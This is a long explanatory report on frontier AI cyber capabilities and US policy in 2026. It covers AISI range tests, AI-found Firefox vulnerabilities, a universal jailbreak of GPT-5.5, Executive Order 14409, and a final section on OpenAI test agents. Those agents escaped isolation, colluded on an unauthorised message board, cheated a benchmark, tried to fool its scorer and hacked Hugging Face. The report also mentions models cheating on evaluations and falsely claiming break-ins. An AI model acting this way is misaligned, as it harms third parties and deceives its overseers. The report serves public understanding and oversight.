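| Model and date of results | "The Last Ones" completed | Average steps out of 32 | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, April | none | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 runs | 22 | none |
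| GPT-5.5, 30 April | 2 of 10 runs | about 22 | none |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 runs | not stated | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 runs | not stated | 3 of 10 runs |

Individual runs varied widely around these averages. Mythos Preview's ten runs in April averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total. Its three complete runs account for 96 of those steps, so the other seven usually ended well short of the end, averaging only about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's overall average. The same calculation gives an average of about 19 or 20 steps for GPT-5.5's eight unfinished runs.

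In April, both models failed "Cooling Tower" on the ordinary IT steps. Their failures are therefore weak evidence of whether the models could attack industrial equipment, as UK AISI pointed out for Mythos Preview. An attacker would also have to complete such steps if the real equipment sat behind a similar network, but not if it was connected directly to the internet.

The newer checkpoint's results matter to anyone who tests models before release, because the institute's assessment of what Mythos Preview could do changed within weeks even though Anthropic had not announced a new model. Chance could explain the rise from three completed runs to six, but it is a less likely explanation for the three completions of "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before.

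It is less clear how much a still larger token budget would help. In April, the institute found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and expected further gains beyond that. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which uses the newer checkpoint, reports a different result. It compares a model's score at the token limit with its score at half the limit, converts the difference into a rate of improvement per tenfold increase in tokens, and counts a rate below one percentage point as a plateau. For example, a model that completed 60% of the steps at 50 million tokens and 63% at 100 million would have a rate of 3 ÷ log₁₀ 2, or about 10 percentage points.

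By that measure, three of the five models in the comparison were still improving on "The Last Ones" at the limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, probably because it could get no further. The newer Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but at a high score. Its remaining failures probably had causes that more tokens alone would not fix, such as a wrong choice early in the run.

### What three successes in ten runs mean

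An agent that completes 30% of its runs has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent runs. At 20%, GPT-5.5's rate on 30 April, the chance is still 89%. For an attacker who needs to get in only once, whether a model ever finishes therefore matters far more than whether it finishes 20% or 30% of the time.

Ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, however. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, ten more runs would produce at least one success only about half the time. The April results also come from too few runs to show which of the two models was the better attacker.

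The 97% figure also depends on the runs being independent. Runs on a range are independent because each attempt starts afresh, but in a real network one failed attempt may alert the defenders.

Attackers are also limited by money. UK AISI describes a measure proposed by Irregular called the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs £65 and one in five succeeds, each success costs £325, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time. The cost per success is high with very small token budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. Attackers who watch their spending would stop near the lowest point, but testers have to go past it to find out the most a model can do.

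### Flaws in Firefox

Someone at AISI had put the flaws into the ranges, or at least knew they were there. Separate evidence comes from models that search widely used software for unknown flaws. Claims about these searches are easy to misread because headlines often fail to distinguish between a reported flaw, a confirmed vulnerability, a working exploit and a patch.

The best-documented case from early 2026 is Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Anthropic chose it because it was a hard target. Security researchers have examined its code for decades, and its engineers continuously "fuzz" it, automatically feeding it malformed input to see what breaks. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks searching the browser for flaws.

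Anthropic submitted 112 reports. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla's engineers confirmed that 22 of them described vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those as high severity. The other 90 or so concerned crashes and logic errors that did not affect security, though most were still worth fixing. Ben Asher and colleagues note that the 14 equal almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox during 2025.

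Mozilla had reason to be wary of AI-assisted bug reports, because earlier ones had included false positives that wasted its engineers' time, according to Thurrott's *Mozilla Partners with Anthropic to Better Secure Firefox*. Anthropic's reports came with minimal test cases, short pieces of input that trigger the fault, so engineers could reproduce each problem quickly. The first batch covered the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Within hours of receiving it, Mozilla began working with Anthropic on the rest of the browser's code.

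Opus 4.6 was much worse at using the flaws than at finding them. VPNCentral's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 helped uncover 22 Firefox vulnerabilities* reports that Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have the model write working exploits, and two succeeded. Both exploits worked only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's protections, so they don't show that the model could have broken into an ordinary user's computer through Firefox.

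Mozilla patched the flaws quickly. According to its *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, engineers validated the first findings, more than a dozen security bugs, and fixed them before the release of Firefox 148. All 22 vulnerabilities had patches when Mozilla and Anthropic announced their work on 6 March. TechRadar's *Anthropic says it found a heap of Firefox security flaws* states that most of the 112 reports led to fixes in Firefox 148 and that fixes for the rest were due in later versions. Mozilla's staff then combined the method with their own knowledge of the code and found dozens more vulnerabilities, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026).

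Firefox is a favourable case for defenders because Mozilla employs security engineers who can check a report and ship a fix within days. By Anthropic's own count, Claude also found more than 500 zero-days in other open-source software. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and finding flaws at this rate helps defenders only if somebody has time to fix them.

### Mythos Preview and its restricted release

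In April, Anthropic made a much larger claim for Mythos Preview, saying that the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Human reviewers had checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Because fewer than 1% of the flaws had been completely patched, Anthropic could publish details of only a few, and outsiders could not verify most of the total.

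Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits, where Opus 4.6 had been weakest. Anthropic repeated the Firefox exploit test, using flaws that Mozilla had already patched, and the new model produced a working exploit 181 times. The test again left out some of the browser's protections, so the result shows a large gain in skill but does not establish that the exploits would work on a real user's computer. AISI's tests independently support the general finding, since the model discovered and exploited vulnerabilities on its own in controlled settings.

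Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. It gave access to only around 40 organisations, including the 12 members of Project Glasswing, a partnership for sharing information among defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). This was meant to let the people who maintain important software find and fix its flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The announcement also prompted the American government to get involved in the release of such models.

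How much this helped depended on how long the head start lasted. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities. AISI's results for GPT-5.5 came out 23 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and by then the public could use GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's API.

The public version of GPT-5.5 had strict safeguards, and OpenAI gave fuller access only to vetted defenders. When AISI tested those safeguards, its staff took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to comply with every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times in response, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might have been more cautious than necessary, or that it had limited access partly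 because it lacked the computing power to serve more customers. The jailbreak is some evidence against the first suggestion, because it shows that a public release can give attackers much of a model's ability despite its safeguards.

If these cyber capabilities are a by-product of general progress, as AISI believed, other developers will reach the same level without aiming for it, and restricting one model can only delay the spread of such capabilities.

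### Was it a jump?

Testers and industry disagreed about whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had departed from the earlier trend in progress. Meserole cited two kinds of evidence when he told Congress that the models had not, and that nobody should have been surprised.

In early 2025, a group of researchers predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%. Mythos Preview later scored 93%, which Meserole considers only slightly above the projection.

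He also listed earlier discoveries in real software. In the summer of 2024, an agent in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found and patched a flaw in the SQLite database. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to find 15 zero-days in open-source projects, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20.

These examples show that models could already find flaws before April 2026. They are weaker evidence that this ability grew at a steady rate, because the projects searched different software with different budgets. The forecast concerned general programming, while on AISI's cyber tasks both models had beaten even the faster of the institute's two trends. The two positions can both be true if models improved at programming about as expected but reached the point where they could complete enough steps reliably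 to finish an attack. In a 32-step attack, for example, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% almost quadruples the share of attacks that succeed.

Meserole represents a body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, companies with some interest in describing their products' dangers as foreseeable and manageable. He still argued that the threat was real, above all for small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which skilled attackers may once have thought not worth the effort.

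### What the ranges left out

AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and they lacked much of the defensive software that companies use. The agent also started inside the network, so the test did not cover breaking in.

UK AISI acknowledged these limits. It concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It advised organisations to take basic security measures: installing updates, controlling access, configuring systems securely and keeping logs.

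Testing without defenders is useful partly because many real networks are poorly defended, so the results apply to them even if they don't apply to a bank. A model that cannot complete an attack on an undefended range is also unlikely to complete one against active defenders. That inference was useful for every model before April 2026, but it no longer applied once models could complete the attack. AISI therefore announced that it would build ranges with monitoring, software that detects intrusions on individual machines, and staff who respond in real time. It later built a hardened network, Zero Energy, for its most difficult tests.

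The ranges also understated the models' abilities in some ways, because the institute used a simple agent and limited how many tokens it could use.

Sperisen and colleagues at RAND think tests with defenders are necessary now that simpler settings are too easy for models, but warn that these tests are significantly more complex and expensive to build and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. A good team might catch a model that gets past an inexperienced one. Two institutes that use different defenders could therefore correctly report different results for the same model.

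In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by a route the designers did not intend has shown some skill, but perhaps at exploiting the test rather than at the kind of attack the test was meant to represent. AISI had only two ranges, so it could not easily check whether a result would hold on a differently built network. It also left the ranges out of its time-horizon estimates because there were so few.

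### AgentCyberRange

The same generation of models looks less capable on AgentCyberRange, a test suite from Fudan University. It came out in June 2026 and anyone can download it, whereas AISI keeps its ranges private. Its web part contains 110 vulnerabilities of 17 types in 15 real web applications, including both zero-days and publicly known flaws. Its network part contains eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines in total.

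Liu and colleagues tried to remove some of the help that earlier tests gave agents. In the hardest version of the web tasks, the agent receives only the address of an application and must find out which pages exist and which are vulnerable. The networks include services with no flaws, which can waste an agent's time. Some also have antivirus software, a simulated operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour, or honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract and expose intruders. When an agent reports a success, a separate program checks the target for evidence. This check is useful because models sometimes claim break-ins they have not achieved.

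The best of the six systems was GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks, or 33.0% and 46.3% with hints.

Telling the agent more about where to look and what kind of flaw to expect doubled its success on web tasks, so a good part of its failure came from not finding the weak spot. Liu and colleagues also observed that agents often missed hidden pages and functions. But this was not the agent's only problem, since it failed two-thirds of the web tasks even with the hints.

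Results also varied considerably between runs. The systems often broke down partway through multi-step attacks, triggered honeypots, and left signs that a defender could notice. Liu and colleagues concluded that the systems were not yet reliable attackers from start to finish. The systems' noisiness matters most for interpreting AISI's results, because "The Last Ones" did not penalise it.

GPT-5.5 completed about 69% of the steps in "The Last Ones" on average, but the gap between that and its 31.7% score on the Fudan networks does not measure the effect of defences, because the two teams counted different things, ran the model in different software and set different limits on its effort. Network size probably does not explain the gap, since the Fudan networks average about 20 machines each, roughly the same as AISI's. To isolate the effect of defences, a tester would have to run the same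 model on the same network with and without them.

The Fudan tests also produced unplanned successes. Some agents altered their attack code until it got past a machine's defences. Others found vulnerabilities that were not part of the benchmark, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program. An agent can evidently find a flaw that the software's makers missed even when it is too erratic to take over a network reliably.

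## April to October 2026: how cyber capability became the trigger for US government review

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software. Eight weeks later, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tied government review of new models to their cyber capabilities. The order was a change of course for Trump, who had revoked Biden's AI order early in his second term and had since resisted proposals that might slow American developers, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

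### The first reaction to Mythos

Around the end of April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first, but without the power to block their release. The White House's cyber office was separately working on a plan to require the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. One official dismissed talk of executive orders as speculation.

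On 4 May, The New York Times reported that the administration was considering a review of models before release. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* describes the review as mandatory and prompted by Mythos. A mandatory review could fit with the plan for access without a veto if companies had to hand over their models but could still release them.

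The Commerce Department announced the next day that CAISI had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, which they had recently renegotiated. SecureWorld concluded that every major American frontier lab now took part in voluntary testing before release, although that count leaves out Meta. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put speed ahead of guardrails to beat China.

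CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers sometimes supplied versions with weaker safeguards so its staff could look for national security risks. The total is evidence of CAISI's experience, but not of how thorough the tests were or how many concerned each danger. The United States therefore already had a voluntary review system run by a civilian department, and CAISI's mandate covered more than cyber.

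Some opponents of regulation thought this was enough. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, endorsed a suggestion by policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies give CAISI any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. The government could then identify threats and coordinate a response without new legislation. The institute warned that a regulatory choke point would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it.

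### The draft that Trump shelved

The White House went ahead with an order, but Trump pulled the draft on 21 May. Arnold & Porter write that he reportedly feared it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models. The draft would reportedly have given officials up to 90 days with a covered model before its release. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June.

The revision seems to have been small. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a comparison of the signed order with leaked text of the draft. The only major difference it identifies is that the government's time to examine a model was cut from 90 days to 30. If the comparison is right, the draft already defined covered models by their cyber capability, and Trump's objection did not change that criterion.

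### Section 3, clause by clause

The rules for new models are in Section 3 of the order, which the government published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the work to three members of his cabinet:

- the Secretary of the Treasury;
- the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the director of the NSA;
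- the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks.

They had 60 days, until 1 August, and had to consult other officials, including the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST.

**Clause (a)** requires a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The officials must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides this in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other War Department representatives.

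That second list does not include the Secretary of Commerce, who takes part in the general consultation through NIST but has no named role in setting the threshold. The order does not mention CAISI, despite its 40 evaluations.

The clause is ambiguous about who decides on individual models. Grammatically, the NSA director's "determination" is the choice of threshold, and the next clause assigns the task of comparing each model with that threshold to "the Federal Government". Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* assumes that the NSA director also designates individual models.

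Developers also cannot easily predict whether the order will apply to them. Biden's reporting threshold was based on computing power, which a company could estimate before training began, but a company cannot calculate its score on a secret test in the same way. Tech Policy Press accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but argues that the government should publish the categories of capability that trigger designation, the standard of evidence and the decision process. A capability threshold has an advantage over one based on computing power, since it can cover a small model that is good at hacking and exempt a large one that is not.

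**Clause (b)** requires the officials to design a voluntary framework together with AI developers. Under it, a developer could:

- ask the government to determine whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

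The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and on how officials may use what they receive.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Breaking Defense (2026), like many other accounts, described the period as the 30 days before publication. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could have access from 2 August, 60 days before the public. Section 3 sets no minimum or maximum time between the partners' access and public release.

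The clause also sets no pass mark, grants no power to refuse a release, and does not specify what should happen if officials find something alarming.

Clause (c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Courts would have blocked such a requirement because, as Just Security explains, the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting Congress to pass a new one.

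The wording limits only the powers that officials can derive from Section 3. It does not prevent an agency from using another law to restrict models.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) identified several ways a voluntary scheme could fail. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review might be too short to reveal the risks. Federal systems holding sensitive details of the models could also attract attackers. The order provided no new money, and CRS noted that it was unclear what resources would be available to build the benchmark.

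### No other danger counts

Cyber capability is the only danger in the order's definition of a covered frontier model. The order does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or AI systems that escape human control. In Biden's order, cyber was one of three examples of a qualifying danger.

The other sections also concern cybersecurity. Section 2 directs agencies to strengthen government networks and create a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Section 4 prioritizes prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

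A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would therefore fall outside the order if it were mediocre at hacking. But once a model has crossed the cyber threshold, Section 3 does not limit the government to cyber tests, so officials may also be able to examine the model's knowledge of biology unless the terms of access prevent it.

Three days later Trump signed the related National Security Presidential Memorandum-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement is closer to the concern about loss of control, but it applies to the government's own use of AI and does not make a model eligible for review before release.

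### The restriction of Claude Fable

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Claude Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, while the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says it removed public access to the models. Both could be true if Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans and had to withdraw the models from everyone.

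An Amazon report about a jailbreak apparently prompted the decision, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Transformer objected that the decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold, and that acting after release disrupted customers everywhere. The officials working on the classified benchmark still had seven weeks until their deadline.

Commerce was also using export law in an unusual way. Under the "deemed export" rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that a model's future answers do not exist until someone asks for them. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had previously said that such potential access alone is not a release.

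Commerce could in principle have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model parameters was part of a Biden-era rule that the bureau rescinded in May 2025. The essay therefore calls the export regulations "a strained fit".

Security and politics are hard to separate in this case. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, and the administration was trying in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer said it was unclear whether officials had acted out of concern for safety or to damage a company they disliked. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and severe critic of the administration, conceded that the action might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. The Commerce Department later reversed the restriction.

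OpenAI faced milder pressure two weeks after the Fable decision. On 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change of plan "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The request had delayed general release by at least 12 days, under a framework that officials had not yet finished.

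### The unpublished framework

The White House told reporters on Monday 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the document with invited companies. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them and reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

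People briefed at the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Their account differs from the order in important ways.

| | Text of the order | Framework, as described to Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
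| Open-weight models | No exemption | Excluded, with no restriction after release |
| Officials involved | The NSA director determines the threshold | Various officials review models, with no single office in charge |
| Security during review | Protection of confidentiality and intellectual property, and against cyber and insider risks | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |

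"National security risks" could include biological weapons, so the framework may cover more than the order does. The phrase could also be a loose description of the cyber threshold by people who had seen the document only at a briefing. The difference matters for a company whose model is strong in biology but average at hacking, and outsiders cannot tell which reading is right without the framework's text.

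Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version, which makes the results more relevant to the final product. AISI had seen results change between versions in May, when a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed an industrial attack that the earlier one could not. But a company that submits a nearly finished model has less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

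Excluding open-weight models leaves a large gap, because their developers cannot recall them after release. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the day after the meetings that officials were considering adding them. Voluntary review would still do little about foreign developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced Chinese models. Chinese companies have much less to gain than American ones from staying on good terms with Washington.

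### Objections to the secrecy and to the NSA's role

The order requires the benchmark to be classified, with good reason, since a public test could show adversaries what the NSA considers dangerous and developers could adjust their models to score just below the threshold. That reasoning applies less easily to the framework, which sets out how companies and the government deal with each other. Trump did not require officials to keep it secret or to publish it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the White House did not respond when asked why it was withholding the document. Officials had told companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

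Critics from different political camps objected to the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public could not work if only technology companies knew what was in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected the "behind-closed-doors" system to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) quotes both. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress attacked what they called an "ad-hoc" strategy.

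Secrecy also affects competition. The companies at the August meetings could plan for a review, while those left out might not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to, as Semafor reported. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* on 9 September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the document published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The disadvantage for smaller companies may be modest for now, since Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. It would grow if one of those companies built a model advanced enough to qualify.

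Representative Lori Trahan objected to the role of the security agencies and co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would place oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Civilian officials can explain their decisions more openly. The NSA has unmatched experience of breaking into systems, but because this is part of its job, its interests may not always match the public's. If a model finds a valuable flaw during review, the agency could want to keep it for espionage, while a software maker would want to patch it. Section 3 does not address this conflict directly, although the clearinghouse in Section 2 is supposed to get flaws fixed.

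The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Conner listed basic matters that were still unclear, including which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect AISI, which relies on early access to American models.

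### Does a voluntary review work as a licence?

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a de facto licensing system, though no single step does. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. In his view, government requests carry an implied threat because companies have seen what can happen to those that fall out with the government.

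People other than Trump's usual opponents also hold this view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, argues that the order was establishing an involuntary approval system from the start and that the Fable and GPT-5.6 decisions proved it.

The argument depends on what companies expect to happen if they refuse. The GPT-5.6 episode supports it, because OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request and waited until officials were satisfied. The Fable restriction is a less direct precedent because it followed a reported jailbreak, and no account shows that Anthropic had refused a review. Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate, since they can learn from the test results. In 2024, long before the Fable decision, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to early government testing.

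Conner worries most about abuse. Without public rules, the administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and refuse the Democratic National Committee the same access, or delay one company's model while letting a rival release its own. He does not allege that either has happened. He would have Congress give the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Such a law would give the government more formal power than the order does, but companies could challenge how that power was used.

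In the autumn the administration added two arrangements that did not depend on cyber capability. One was a voluntary accord that Trump and the leaders of several large technology companies signed on 29 September, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them and a board committee to consider the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open the possibility of making these steps law later.

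On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The task force has a broad remit to coordinate federal work on AI, but Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

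*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gave the licensing argument much stronger support in December. It reported that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compared this to a secret regulatory regime, but thought it looked like smart and proactive governance. He did not identify the models or explain what rejection involved, so it is unclear whether any company tried to release a model against the government's wishes.

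VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked companies to pause research that might help break encryption. Two days later, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA was disputing such accounts. Its denial concerned the encryption research, so it does not settle whether the administration had rejected models. VandeHei wrote that officials were still keeping the heavier regulation "under wraps".

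### Why the government chose cyber

The administration has not publicly explained why it left other dangers out of the definition. The documents and reporting support several partial explanations, but most account for the order's timing or form better than for its exclusive focus on cyber.

Mythos's role in prompting the government to act is well documented. Officials were briefing companies within about a month of the announcement, and press accounts at the time named the model as the catalyst. The claim that Mythos also determined the scope of the order is an inference. Officials could have required a general review of powerful models, since CAISI already had a mandate to test for several dangers. But Mythos had just found flaws in every major operating system, which gave them a specific problem to solve, and no biological result had produced a comparable public event.

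**Agencies with staff and authority.** The order gives the NSA a central role, and Biden had already told the agency in 2024 to prepare for classified cyber testing. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skill and personnel to test the best models for weaknesses, noting that tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters. The claim that this capacity led officials to choose cyber is an inference, however. They may have chosen cyber first and then picked the agency that knew most about it. Staffing also cannot explain why the order omits nuclear weapons, since the Department of Energy has its own nuclear experts and Biden had ordered it to do testing in that area.

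**Benefit to defenders.** This explanation has the most support in the order itself. Trump wanted hospitals, banks and utilities to have access to powerful models, and Section 3 lists strengthening critical infrastructure as a reason to give trusted partners early access. Early access is unusually useful in cybersecurity because defenders can use a model to find flaws and patch them before attackers get access to it. A few weeks of early access to a model that is dangerous in biology would not let a country develop and distribute a vaccine. This makes a short review before release more attractive for cyber than for biology. Still, no public document shows that officials left biology out for this reason.

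According to press reports, Trump withdrew the May draft over concerns about competition with China. Those concerns probably explain why the government gets 30 days instead of 90. They are a poor explanation for the choice of cyber capability as the trigger, because the leaked draft apparently had the same definition. Officials might have kept the first draft narrow because of China, but this is speculation.

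Free-market groups opposed new regulation in May, and Trump condemned "overly burdensome regulation" in the first section of the order, so a narrow order was probably easier for him to sign than a broad one. The evidence that AI companies secured the narrow definition is much weaker. Sources at leading companies told Axios in May that they were cooperating with the White House, and no public account describes a company getting biological weapons or loss of control removed from a draft.

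Divisions inside the administration may also have mattered. According to the commentary on LessWrong, the order was a win for officials worried about safety and a loss for those around David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who wanted faster development. Both groups may have been able to agree on cybersecurity because it let the safety-minded officials review models and let Sacks's side present the policy as national defence. That would explain why the order looks strict to critics of regulation and narrow to people worried about other dangers, but it rests on an outsider's reading of the politics.

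## July to December 2026: real break-ins, an open-weight model and a hardened test network

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into another company's computers. American officials were still drafting their framework for reviewing new models at the time. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built, and attackers were using AI agents against real organisations.

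### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents had left a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for it. In its first explanation, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on obtaining the solution (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

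Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI and found a more complicated motive. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning.

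Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. The activity began with an agent that had concluded it could not solve its task legitimately. Within four hours, the agents had a method of cheating that worked on every ExploitGym task. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they spent days trying to make their results look legitimate. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort. Their most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others were looking for credentials or the answers to particular tasks.

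An internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI delayed the release of its next major model, Astra, while it re-examined its safety practices.

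The behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The company conceded that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

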